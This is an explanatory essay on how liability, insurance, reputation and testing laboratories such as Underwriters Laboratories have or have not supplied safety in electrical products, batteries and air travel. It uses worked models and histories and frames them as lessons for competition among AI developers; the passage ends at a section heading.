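# How commercial incentives have supplied safety, or failed to, in air travel and consumer products, and what that shows about AI

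## How a firm decides what to spend on safety

Firms that sell dangerous products, from light switches to aircraft, spend money on preventing accidents partly because the law requires it and partly because accidents cost them money. The economics of product safety deals mostly with the second reason. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some people expect competition to push AI developers into cutting corners. The abstract of a talk called *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem* points out that, if they are right, someone has to explain why firms in other private markets do not cut corners more often.

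Commercial incentives have a mixed record on safety in air travel and consumer products. For more than a century, American makers of electrical fittings have sent their products to private laboratories for testing before sale, under a system that fire insurers helped build. But Boeing sold the 737 MAX airliner with a flight-control system that helped cause two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The two cases differ in safety in advance, meaning the precautions a firm takes before its product has caused the harm they prevent. When does the pursuit of profit lead firms to take such precautions?

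### The share of the harm borne

A small piece of arithmetic describes the decision. A firm spends x dollars on safety for each unit it sells. The more it spends, the lower the chance p(x) that the unit causes an accident, and an accident does L dollars' worth of harm. The firm itself expects to pay only a fraction s of that harm. This fraction is the share of the harm borne, and s = 1 means all of it. A firm that looks only at its own costs picks the x that makes

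x + s · p(x) · L

as small as possible. Society bears the whole of the harm, whoever ends up paying the bills, so it wants the x that the firm would pick at s = 1. The law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called that amount the efficient level of care.

For a product with p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/10) and L = $10,000, one unit in a hundred causes an accident if the firm spends nothing on safety, and each additional $7 or so of spending halves the risk. Setting the derivative of the firm's costs to zero gives x = 10·ln(10s). If s is 0.1 or less, the firm spends nothing on safety.

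| Share of harm borne (s) | Safety spending per unit | Chance of an accident | Expected harm per unit | Part of that harm the firm pays | Spending plus all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23 | 0.1% | $10 | $10 | $33 |
| 0.25 | $9 | 0.4% | $40 | $10 | $49 |
| 0.1 | $0 | 1% | $100 | $10 | $100 |

Even at s = 1, some accidents remain. Spending another $10 on top of the $23 would remove only about $6 of expected harm, so nobody would gain from it. The firm's own accident bill is $10 in every row, so a firm cannot tell from that bill alone whether its product is as safe as it should be or ten times as dangerous.

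A low s also distorts the firm's decision whether to sell a product. Suppose a unit is worth $25 more than it costs to make, before counting safety spending and accidents. At s = 0.25, the firm counts only $19 of those costs, so it expects a profit of about $6 and sells the product. The full costs are $49, so people as a whole would be better off without it.

Harm from a product can cost the firm money in several ways. Customers who fear the product buy elsewhere or pay less for it. Insurers raise premiums or refuse cover. Victims sue. Regulators levy fines and order recalls, and they can also require a minimum x whatever the firm's s. If courts made a firm pay for all the harm from one accident in four, and it suffered no other losses from accidents, its s would be 0.25.

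### What customers know

Customers alone can lead a firm to spend enough on safety if they know the danger. Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that demand for a risky product depends on its full price, which is the shop price plus the damage the buyer should expect from accidents. In the example, a unit with no safety spending is $23 cheaper to make than one with the efficient amount, but it carries $90 more in expected harm. An informed buyer would rather pay the extra $23, so a seller who skimps loses the sale, and s is in effect 1 without any court action.

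The National Commission on Product Safety had reported that the American public faced many unreasonably hazardous products, and reformers believed that making sellers bear accident costs instead of consumers would discourage the more hazardous grades. Oi replied that economic theory does not support this conclusion, and that under fairly plausible conditions producer liability could even increase the output of riskier grades. Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, objected that product safety is a problem only where consumers are poorly informed, so policy advice from a model that assumes full information is suspect. Oi (1974), in a rejoinder also called *The Economics of Product Safety*, answered that policy should minimise the sum of accident and prevention costs, a goal he thought Goldberg had largely ignored. They were partly arguing about different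 things. Oi's goal, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is hard to dispute. But whether customers push a firm towards it depends on what they can see, and on that question Goldberg has the stronger argument.

Information asymmetry exists when the seller knows more about a product's danger than the buyer, insurer or regulator. The classic treatment is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged probably the most important single contribution to the literature on the subject. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price, p, and owners offer only the cars they value at less than p. The average car on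 offer then has quality p/2, which makes it worth three-quarters of p to a buyer, so he will not pay p for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them, and in the end nobody trades.

Safety is a kind of quality, and selling safe and unsafe products at a single price discourages makers from supplying it. A maker who spends $23 on a precaution that no customer can see gets the same price as a rival who spends nothing. Akerlof observed that in such markets most of the return on good quality goes to sellers as a group, and little to the seller who supplied it. He also saw that anyone able to identify and guarantee quality could profit from the gap between what owners would accept and what buyers would pay. A testing laboratory fills roughly this role.

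Buyers who cannot inspect a product can still punish its maker later by no longer buying from it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that threat is strong enough to keep a firm to its promises. Their model assumes that all customers learn of any cheating by the next period and never forget it. Even then, the threat fails in a perfectly competitive market, because price only covers cost and a firm has no future profit to lose. Reputation works only where price is far enough above cost that the future profit a firm would lose by cheating outweighs the one-time gain.

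Their condition is that the profit from one period of cheating must be less than (1 + r)/r times the profit from one period of honest production, where r is the interest rate per period. A period is the time between one purchase and the next, so the multiple is smaller for products that people replace less often. At an interest rate of 5% a year, it is 21 for a product bought every year. For one replaced every ten years, the interest compounds to 63% a period and the multiple falls to about 2.6. The threat of losing repeat sales is also weaker when a danger is rare, because most customers never find out about it. Of every hundred buyers of the most dangerous version in the table, ninety-nine never have an accident.

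Sometimes customers notice the harm but blame the whole industry. Klein and Leffler remark that where buyers cannot identify the maker, every firm in the industry loses some future sales when one sells a bad product. Suppose ten equal firms share such losses evenly. Each bears a tenth of the harm from its own accidents, so s = 0.1 and each spends nothing on safety. Each then loses $100 a unit, most of it because of the other nine firms' accidents. If all ten spent $23 a unit on safety, each would lose only $33 a unit, including the safety spending. This is a collective action problem, because all the firms would gain if all took care, but each gains by taking less care than the others.

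### People who never bought the product

The full-price argument covers only buyers, but a car with bad brakes can also kill a pedestrian. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses this example, drawn from a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens. Harm to people who neither make nor buy the product is an externality. Suppose half of the expected harm in the worked example falls on bystanders, and customers care only about their own half. Then s = 0.5, the firm spends about $16, and the risk is twice what it should be. Giving customers better information would not help, because they already know about the harm they would bear themselves.

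Bystanders can still sue, but some victims never learn who hurt them and others cannot prove it. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: the chance that an injurer never faces a suit, whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that existing practice, seen broadly, follows these considerations sensibly enough, with lawsuits mainly governing ordinary accidents and regulators directly constraining the large hazards to health and the environment.

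### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot pay out more than it has. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it had done $30,000 of harm, so s cannot rise above 0.3 however severe the court is. Deterrence is weaker when a firm could cause more harm than it could ever pay for, which is called the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then run it with too little care. If the possible loss is $1 billion, s is at most 0.1, and at that level the firm in the table spends nothing. Deterrence therefore weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the firm could pay.

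The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for every accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that negligence works better when firms have few assets, because a firm that takes due care avoids payment entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. In the worked example, a firm that meets the $23 standard of care pays nothing more. Meeting the standard is cheaper than skimping as long as the firm could pay at least about 37% of the harm. At that level, strict liability would lead it to spend only $13 on care. The calculation follows Shavell in assuming that spending on care does not reduce what the firm has left to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds instead that when care costs money, firms take more of it under strict liability.

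Insurance could correct this if the insurer covered the whole loss and set the premium by how careful the firm is. The firm would then pay the full p(x)·L in its premium and choose the efficient x. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy such a policy. For the man with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on full cover would go towards losses he would never have had to pay without insurance.

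Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. Shavell thought insurers could check the installation of a safety device fairly cheaply but would struggle to check conduct. For example, a fully insured utility has less reason to train its reactor operators well if its insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. In his model, a duty to buy full cover produces the efficient amount of care if insurers can observe care, but no care at all if they cannot. The latter is usually worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured firm still fears losing its own assets. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell again found that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and reduce it when they cannot.

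A safety rule works even when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, because the firm must comply before it may sell anything. But in the example, a rule requiring $23 of spending would cut the risk to 0.1% and still leave others to bear the remaining $10 of expected harm per unit, so the firm would go on selling some products that are not worth their full cost. The regulator must also know that $23 is the right amount. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell weighs what regulators don't know against the gaps in liability and concludes that society generally does best to use both.

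### Firms that do not know the danger

All of this assumes that the firm knows p(x). A firm that believes the risk is a quarter of its true size behaves as if its share of the harm were also a quarter of its true size. Even if it expects to pay for every accident, it may spend $9 instead of $23. The two shortfalls multiply, so a firm that bears half of the harm and perceives a fifth of the risk acts as though s were 0.1 and spends nothing. Larger damages can offset a modest underestimate, but they do not change what a firm spends if it thinks its product is harmless.

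Experience corrects such mistakes, but slowly when accidents are rare. A maker that has sold a hundred units of the most dangerous version in the table still has about a 37% chance of having seen no accident (0.99 to the hundredth power). The firm also learns this way only after people have been injured. It could test before sale instead, but a firm with a low s has less reason to pay for testing, since it would keep only a small part of the savings from whatever it discovered. An outside body can make up for the firm's ignorance only if it knows more than the firm does, and when a technology is new there may be no such body.

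### Profit as the only motive

Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and the calculation above also leaves out conscience. This is a simplification, because the people who run, finance and work for companies often care what their products do to others. Askell and colleagues therefore regard the pure profit-seeker as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating firms as if they care only about profit can lead them to behave that way.

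The model does not capture the worst case, because a company can spend less on safety than a well-informed and perfectly selfish owner would. The model assumes that whoever sets the safety budget x also knows the risk p(x) and bears every later cost. In an actual company, the engineer who knows the risk and the executive who sets the budget are often different people, and the executive may have left before the lawsuits arrive.

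## Electrical products: insurers and testing laboratories

Electric light reached New York's streets in 1880, when the Brush Electric Company lit Broadway and Madison Square with arc lamps, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. Arc lamps were very bright and ran on high voltages. Two years later, Thomas Edison's company began powering small indoor bulbs from a generating station on Pearl Street, through low-voltage cables under the pavement. His competitors mostly hung their wires from poles. Poles cost much less than trenches and insulated cables, according to a City University of New York history of the city's lighting.

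Some of the harm from that choice was an externality, borne by people outside the lighting companies. The companies' wires ran among telegraph, telephone, police and fire wires, so a man repairing one firm's line could touch another firm's current. In October 1889 a Western Union lineman died this way near the Tweed Courthouse, and History News Network recounts how his burning body hung in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. Nobody ever established whose current had killed him, so the courts could not hold any firm liable.

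State laws of 1884 and 1885 already required companies to put their wires underground in any city of 500,000 people or more. Western Union challenged the laws and lost in April 1889, when the federal circuit court in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York* upheld them as a police regulation. But most wires stayed above ground. After another coroner's inquiry that year called for immediate action, Mayor Hugh Grant asked the Board of Electrical Control to have badly insulated wires removed. The board did not adopt his motion, and four days later he ordered the companies to turn off the arc lights.

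The companies went to court again, this time against the mayor, in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, which Judge Van Brunt decided. An injunction protected their wires for a while, but once it ended, city workers cut down miles of wire. According to an early 1890 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, lighting companies were practically going out of business, the Brush Company had discharged all its men, and the city was preparing to go back to gas.

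Edison used the deaths against his competitors. In 1887 the Edison Electric Light Company had issued a pamphlet, *A Warning*, which reprinted reports of people killed by high-voltage alternating current, the system his rivals were starting to sell. In a November 1889 article, *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, he argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths to manholes, houses, shops and offices (quoted in Clarke and Cooke, *The ‘Old AI’*, 2022). He preferred to ban alternating current.

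In private, Edison was looking for another way to attack his rivals. On 31 October 1889 he wrote to Jacob Hobart Herrick, suggesting that the city had authorised the United States Illuminating Company to run wires only underground, and asking for copies of the resolutions. When they came, he wrote on Herrick's reply that the *Evening Post* might bring out the point. A firm with a safer product can gain by publicising the dangers of a rival's, but it will favour the remedy that hurts the rival most, even if another would save more lives.

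### Did Thomson-Houston hold back?

Clarke and Cooke report a more encouraging case, in which the Thomson-Houston Electric Company refused to install alternating current in homes until it had a more effective transformer, while Westinghouse went ahead without the same precautions. If they are right, Thomson-Houston gave up sales in advance for the sake of safety. But Clarke and Cooke are not historians, and they warn that Clarke thinks their essay more likely than not contains an important error.

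The danger they describe was real, because 1,000 volts could enter a house if the insulation between a transformer's coils failed. A transformer is a pair of coils that raises or lowers the voltage of an alternating current. It let suppliers send power at 1,000 volts over thin wires, well beyond the mile or two that direct current could cover, and reduce it to 110 volts for the customer. Elihu Thomson, the company's chief inventor, sketched two protections in March 1885: a fuse on the high-voltage side, and a connection to the ground on the low-voltage side that would carry stray current away from the lamps.

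Drawing on Thomson's letters, the historian W. Bernard Carlson (1995) reports in *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm* that Thomson-Houston was advertising alternating-current generators by the end of 1886, before it had sold any. Westinghouse installed its first system in Buffalo that November. Thomson-Houston shipped its first machine in May 1887, so any holding back lasted about six months. It installed 22 more systems by the end of the year.

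Safety explains only part of the gap. In February 1887 Thomson told Charles Coffin, who ran the company's sales and finance, that the work had outgrown his workshop and that the factory was too busy to help. He also wanted to launch a complete system of generators, transformers and safety devices designed to work together. Patents were another obstacle. The Patent Office had rejected all of Thomson's applications for alternating-current distribution, and Westinghouse held a broad patent on it until the two firms agreed to share rights in August 1887. In a filmed interview of 1932, which Edison Tech Center's *Elihu Thomson* transcribes, Thomson attributed the delay to safety, saying that the company had built the system but did not think it safe until he developed the grounded connection. But he was speaking more than 40 years later, and the 1885 sketch already included the connection. Carlson's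 evidence supports the view that Thomson cared a good deal about safety, but not that the company refused to sell the system.

Thomson proposed to fit every power station that used Thomson-Houston's alternating-current equipment with the latest protective devices and to advertise the difference. Westinghouse would then have to follow, but would find it hard to catch up because Thomson-Houston controlled the patents on the best devices. Coffin's sales department did not take up the plan. The company's customers were local utilities, which had to spend between $4 and $8 on equipment for each dollar of sales, and their investors wanted them to start selling current quickly. Many utilities left out the safety devices, used poorly insulated wire and employed careless linemen.

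Thomson told Coffin it was "better not to have the business than incur the risks". In October 1889, Coffin asked him for an article called "How to Make Electricity Safe", after a telephone wire had fallen across the 1,000-volt lines of a New York utility that used the company's equipment. Thomson refused because the utility had installed the equipment badly and he would not defend it. The factory had turned down his improved transformer because it would cost more to make.

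Oi's argument that informed buyers pay for safety fails here because most of the people at risk were linemen, passers-by and householders, who did not choose the equipment. Lack of information was not the cause, since the utilities could have learned what a fuse or a ground connection was for.

### How the insurers' money worked

Fire insurers, by contrast, had to pay when a building burned down. In 1881, a year before Pearl Street opened, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued one of the earliest sets of rules for electrical installation. (An underwriter is an insurer, or an insurer's employee, who decides which risks to cover and at what price.) Clarke and Cooke report that insurers then charged less for buildings that followed such rules and used approved products.

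A made-up example shows why a discount can work. Suppose a building's expected fire loss is $100 a year with bad wiring and $40 with good wiring, which costs an extra $30 a year. An owner with full insurance at a flat premium saves $30 a year by choosing the bad wiring, which is moral hazard. If the insurer takes $60 off the premium for good wiring, the owner gains $30 a year by installing it. The discount brings the owner's s back to 1 for fire damage to the building. But if good wiring also prevents $20 a year of expected harm from electric shock, a fire insurer has no reason to add that to the discount.

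Insurers also knew more about electrical fires than most owners or electricians did, because a group of insurers saw claims from thousands of buildings, while a single owner might never see a fire. Shavell's condition that insurers be able to observe care was easy to meet, because an inspector could look at the wiring before the walls were closed and the policy began.

The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 tested this arrangement on a large scale. Miles of electrical wiring ran through temporary buildings faced with plaster and jute. In 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, which led the fair's director, Daniel Burnham, to strengthen the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. The insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire underwriters, to examine the exhibits and the fire alarms. They then wrote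 the policies, at least partly because of his inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016). That book is an authorised history and praises the laboratory freely, but it also records that some electrical fires still broke out at the fair.

Merrill had already tried to persuade his Boston employer to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the board had turned him down. After the fair, insurers and some manufacturers backed the idea. In 1894 he opened a laboratory with a bench and a few instruments above a fire patrol station in Chicago. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

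Its first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that the paper did not burn but did absorb water, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation. Ellen Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, reports 75 tests in the first year and 1,000 in the first five. In 1898 the laboratory published its first list of approved fittings and devices.

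An owner who wanted the insurer's discount told the electrician to use fittings on the list. The electrician asked the supplier for them, and a maker without a listing lost the order. Makers therefore had a reason to pay for better switches even though insurers had never sold them a policy. A certification mark is a label showing that an independent laboratory has tested a product against a published standard. The mark also solved Akerlof's problem for buyers, who could now tell which of two identical-looking sockets had been tested.

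Passing one test would not have been enough, because a firm could submit a careful sample and then make something cheaper. In 1906 UL began a label service under which its inspectors visited factories and checked production against a handbook written for each product. Between 1915 and 1923 the output of labels rose from 50 million a year to 50 million a month. In about 1916, roughly half the products submitted passed. Makers whose products failed could fix the fault and try again, and a good part of the safety presumably came from these fixes. Merrill recalled that when the laboratory criticised some of the standard fire sprinklers of the day, their makers came to see him and began making the changes.

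For 14 years, households bought electric irons that UL, the leading laboratory, would not list. An iron that came out in 1912 became very popular, although the early models often started fires when people left the current on. Wernick reports that UL did not list a flat iron until 1926, when one arrived with automatic temperature control. Because an iron was not part of a building's wiring, customers could buy one without an insurer's inspector or an electrician checking it.

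### From private rules to law

By the mid-1890s several sets of wiring rules competed in the United States, and a firm selling nationally could find that a method one insurer required broke another's rules. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers combined the rules in the National Electrical Code of 1897. The code covered how electricians should install wiring, while UL judged the devices used in it. UL, the National Board of Fire Underwriters and the National Fire Protection Association, which came to maintain the code, set out this division of labour in a 1914 agreement.

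None of these bodies could make anyone obey. The code gained legal force when a city or state adopted it as law, employed inspectors and refused to approve installations that broke it. The same encyclopedia's entry on UL quotes a security writer, Robert Cook, who explains that only a government body can approve products, though people often think UL does. He adds that many of these government bodies first require a test by UL or another laboratory.

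Combining private standards with public law covers some of the weaknesses of each. A building code binds even owners without insurance and contractors without assets. A city council would have struggled to write a standard for snap switches, but it could adopt one from people who had seen thousands fail. However, if the private committee sets a standard too low, or writes it to suit the firms that sit on the committee, the city ends up enforcing a bad standard.

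### Who paid the laboratory

Insurers' groups funded the laboratory, first the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association, and later the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which took over and financed its fireproof headquarters. Insurers had good reason to want strict tests, because an insurer that trusted a lenient one would pay for the resulting fires. The National Board and the laboratory did not always get along. A National Board official worried that the laboratory would draw his organisation into lawsuits from manufacturers, and cited disputes over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill complained that the board's publicity exaggerated its contributions.

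The insurers and the laboratory separated in 1917, according to the laboratory's history, or about a year earlier, according to Wernick's chronology. From then on, manufacturers' fees paid for the testing, so the laboratory depended on the firms it was judging. A laboratory that failed too many products might lose customers to one known to be more lenient.

UL had several protections against leniency. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and it did not consult on engineering for manufacturers whose products had failed. Councils of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed its findings. Manufacturers also had reason to pay for the mark only as long as insurers and building inspectors trusted it. Klein and Leffler's reasoning applies to a testing laboratory as well as to a manufacturer, because a lenient test brings in one fee but puts all later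 fees at risk if someone eventually notices. Insurers reading fire claims were well placed to notice, since electrical fires leave evidence within a few years and every listed product carries the laboratory's name.

The protection is weaker where failures are rare or slow to appear, or where several laboratories compete for the same manufacturers. American firms can now choose among several laboratories that the federal workplace safety agency recognises. Competition keeps prices down, but it may also let manufacturers shop for a more lenient examiner. It is hard to tell how often this happens, and the laboratory's own history is a poor source on the question.

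### Fire before shock

If fire insurers paid for most of the early testing, one would expect protection against fire to have developed before protection against shock, because an insurer that covered only the building lost no money when a householder was electrocuted by a lamp.

Much of UL's early work concerned fire, the risk that insurers covered. Its first test looked at whether a material burned, and its first written standard dealt with fire doors. Asbestos is the most uncomfortable example of this focus. The authorised history says that UL and other fire experts helped make it popular in homes and schools, where it slowed fires and, by the book's account, saved many lives. It later proved deadly to people who inhaled it when mining, making or removing it, and fire insurance did not cover their illnesses.

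Thomson's ground connection fits this pattern too. He drew it in 1885 and used it in his own house, but the National Electrical Code did not require grounding for ordinary household supplies until 1913. The delay may be partly due to the insurers' priorities and, at least in the earlier years, to Thomson-Houston's control of the patents for the best safety devices.

Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Many precautions prevent both fires and shocks. Sound insulation and covers over live metal, for example, keep current away from both timber and fingers. Wernick lists three questions that UL asked about consumer products, the first of which was about the danger of shock. In 1916 UL's journal was printing reports of linemen and labourers killed by high-voltage wires alongside its reports of fires. By 1923 UL also had a council for casualty protection. Casualty insurers cover injuries,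 so by then part of the insurance industry had a financial reason to prevent them.

The ground-fault circuit interrupter, which came much later, did the most to separate the danger of electric shock from the danger of overheated wires. A household fuse might carry 15 amperes before it cuts the power, which protects the wire from overheating. But about a tenth of an ampere through the chest can stop a person's heart, and the fuse will not react to a current that small. The interrupter compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. If some is missing, it may be passing through somebody's body to the ground, so the device cuts the power within a few hundredths of a second. American household versions trip at a difference of about five thousandths of an ampere, one three-thousandth of the current the fuse would allow.

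Charles Dalziel, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the American version of the ground-fault circuit interrupter in 1961, after years of measuring how much current people could tolerate. The National Electrical Code first required interrupters only seven years later, in its 1968 edition, for underwater lights in swimming pools. It added outdoor and bathroom sockets during the 1970s and kitchen sockets in 1987.

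That sequence gives the hypothesis little support. Insurers had stopped funding UL more than 40 years before Dalziel's invention, so their budget can hardly explain its date. Detecting a few thousandths of an ampere quickly, cheaply and without constant false alarms was also difficult before modern electronics. A laboratory with money for research on electric shock might have sped up the work, but nothing here shows that it would have succeeded.

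The death counts cannot settle the question either. Electrocutions of all kinds killed roughly a thousand Americans a year in the late 1960s and fewer than 500 by the early 2000s, although the country used far more electricity by then. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, once estimated that about 300 people a year were electrocuted in and around the home, and that interrupters could prevent more than two-thirds of those deaths. By the early 2000s, it estimated that electrocutions involving consumer products were below 200 a year. The interrupter probably accounts for much of the decline. But grounded sockets, plastic-cased tools and better emergency care spread during the same period, and the code mostly applied to new or rewired buildings, so the interrupter's benefit came gradually. These figures also begin half a century too late to show what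 fire insurers neglected.

The laboratory did put fire first in its early work, and the asbestos case shows how badly a test can miss a harm that its sponsor does not pay for. But the evidence does not establish the stronger claim that the insurers' interests delayed protection against shock by decades.

### Batteries without a mark

Lithium-ion batteries in hoverboards and electric bicycles brought back the problem of the electric iron. A lithium-ion cell stores a lot of energy next to a flammable liquid. If a cell is defective or overcharged, it can heat itself until it catches fire and ignites the cells around it. The fire spreads in seconds and is hard to put out. A buyer cannot see inside the pack, and a badly made one may work normally for months.

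Hoverboards, self-balancing boards with two wheels, became a popular Christmas present in 2015. Many came from small factories in China through online sellers, and there was no dedicated safety standard for them. Between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, the Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states, with more than $2 million in property damage. The testing laboratory UL produced a standard, UL 2272, within weeks of the first fires. The Commission then told makers and sellers that it would regard boards that did not meet the standard as defective. In July 2016, ten firms recalled more than half a million boards that were already in people's homes.

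UL published a safety standard for the electrical systems of electric bicycles, UL 2849, in 2020, before the worst of the fires, but nobody had to follow it. New York's delivery workers were buying cheap bicycles and spare batteries, often uncertified, and charging them overnight in crowded apartment buildings. The city's fire department counted 4 deaths from fires involving such batteries in 2021, 6 in 2022 and 18 in 2023, and some of the dead were neighbours who had never owned an electric bicycle.

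The insurers' old method worked poorly for this trade. An inspector can check a building's wiring once and adjust the premium, but cannot check a battery that a tenant carries upstairs every evening. The overseas maker may have no assets in the United States, and victims may be unable to identify it, which makes it nearly impossible to collect damages. Shops used to provide another check, because a large retailer has a reputation to protect and a legal department, and can refuse goods without a safety certification mark. An online marketplace can list products from thousands of sellers without examining any of the products. In July 2024 the Commission ruled that Amazon was a distributor of certain goods it stored and shipped for other sellers, including hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and so had duties when those goods proved dangerous. Amazon challenged the ruling in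 court in 2025.

New York City replaced the missing commercial pressure with a law. Since September 2023 nobody may sell, lease or rent an electric bicycle, an electric scooter or a battery for one in the city unless an accredited laboratory has certified it to the relevant UL standard. American cities regulated wiring the same way a century earlier, by making a private standard written by engineers compulsory.

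Deaths fell from 18 in 2023 to 6 in 2024, but the department counted slightly more fires, 277 compared with 268. A ban on sales leaves old batteries in use, and riders can still order uncertified ones from outside the city. Public warnings, more outdoor charging and luck may also have helped reduce deaths, so we cannot tell from one year's figures how much the law contributed. Its effect should grow as old batteries wear out, if inspectors can stop uncertified ones from replacing them.

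The main argument for a national rule is that a city can fine a local shop more easily than a seller abroad. In April 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Commission to turn the voluntary battery standards into a mandatory federal standard. A majority of the commissioners also voted that spring to propose their own rule, but President Trump removed three of them soon afterwards. No federal standard was in force at the end of 2025.

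## What an air crash costs an airline or aircraft maker

Airlines look like the best case for market discipline. The whole country knows the airline's name within hours of a crash, whereas it may be impossible to identify who made a battery that caught fire. Most of the dead are usually customers, so relatively little of the harm falls on outsiders. Other customers also hear about crashes through the press. In the year to September 1989, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets, or 138 for every thousand deaths, according to a count reprinted in Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991). It ran seven about cancer, or 0.02 per thousand deaths.

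Passengers know much less about an airline's safety before it has a crash than afterwards. In 1979–86 the chance of dying on an American domestic jet flight was about one in 7.4 million. At that rate, somebody who took 100 flights a year would fly for an average of 74,000 years before dying in a crash, so flying with an airline teaches a passenger almost nothing about how safe it is. Airlines also rarely advertise their safety records. Savage suggests in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that such advertising could put people off flying altogether.

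The costs of a crash to an airline include the wrecked aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost bookings. Insurance covers most of the direct costs, but an airline cannot insure against a loss of demand, as Borenstein and Zimmerman point out in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988).

### Reading the loss from a share price

Economists have mostly estimated what a crash costs a company with event studies, which measure how far a share price moved after an event, beyond what the whole market's movement explains. If the price reflects the profits investors expect, an unexplained fall is an estimate of the future profit lost because of the event.

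An invented airline has a stock-market value of $1 billion, and its shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day after a crash, the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares should fall by 0.6%. They fall by 2.1%. The estimated loss from the crash is the other 1.5%, or $15 million.

One such fall could be chance, because an airline's share price may easily differ from its predicted level by 2% on an uneventful day. But over 62 independent crashes, the typical error in the average is only about a quarter of a percentage point (2 divided by the square root of 62), so chance is a poor explanation for an average fall of 1.5%.

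Other news can distort estimates of how a crash affects share prices. Shares in McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the DC-10 airliner, fell nearly 7% on 19 July 1989, probably because the company had announced unexpectedly large losses that day. A DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, on the same day, but after the market had closed.

### What airlines lose

Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of about 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. Rose puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report the same study's figure as $4.5 million without naming a price year, so inflation may account for some of the gap. Either amount was less than the price of a new jet airliner.

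Borenstein and Zimmerman also estimated how many passengers each airline would have carried without the crash. They found virtually no loss of demand up to 1977, when the federal government still controlled fares and routes. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, after deregulation had begun, the loss over four months totaled 10–15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. This estimate was at best borderline statistically significant.

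The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Rose calculates that the lost traffic after deregulation would have cost an airline more than $100 million in revenue on average, far more than the fall in its share value. An airline saves little when some of its seats are empty, so lower costs cannot explain the gap. The airlines that lost the most revenue also did not have the largest falls in share value. The share-price estimate deserves more weight because it is based on 62 accidents instead of 13, but it may be too low for the years after deregulation.

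Passenger numbers can also understate the damage if an airline cuts fares to fill its seats. Zotova (2017), in *Post-crash airline pricing*, found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the months right after its Flight 261 crashed off California in 2000. Savage reports a study of crashes in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, which found that an airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average. That adds up to roughly half a month's traffic, several times the American estimate.

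Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, asked whether investors react differently to a crash when the airline is to blame. By Rose's account, they divided 56 accidents from 1964 to 1987 into 34 that involved pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. The estimated fall after the other crashes was about half as large, but very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market does not penalise blameless airlines. Rose is more cautious, because a statistical test could not rule out equal losses for the two groups.

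Mitchell and Maloney also found that, over the five years after an at-fault accident, an airline's extra liability premiums came to about 90% of one year's pre-crash premium, or an average of about 18% a year. Together with higher premiums for insuring its aircraft, this cost the airline about $10 million in 1990 dollars, enough to explain a third to a half of the fall in share value. The estimate for aircraft insurance was sensitive to the method.

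A surcharge of that size would repay only a small part of the claims from a major crash. Moses and Savage report that insurers usually based premiums on the whole industry's safety record instead of the individual carrier's. Crew training and daily maintenance are harder for an insurer to check than a building's wiring.

### Switching airlines or staying at home

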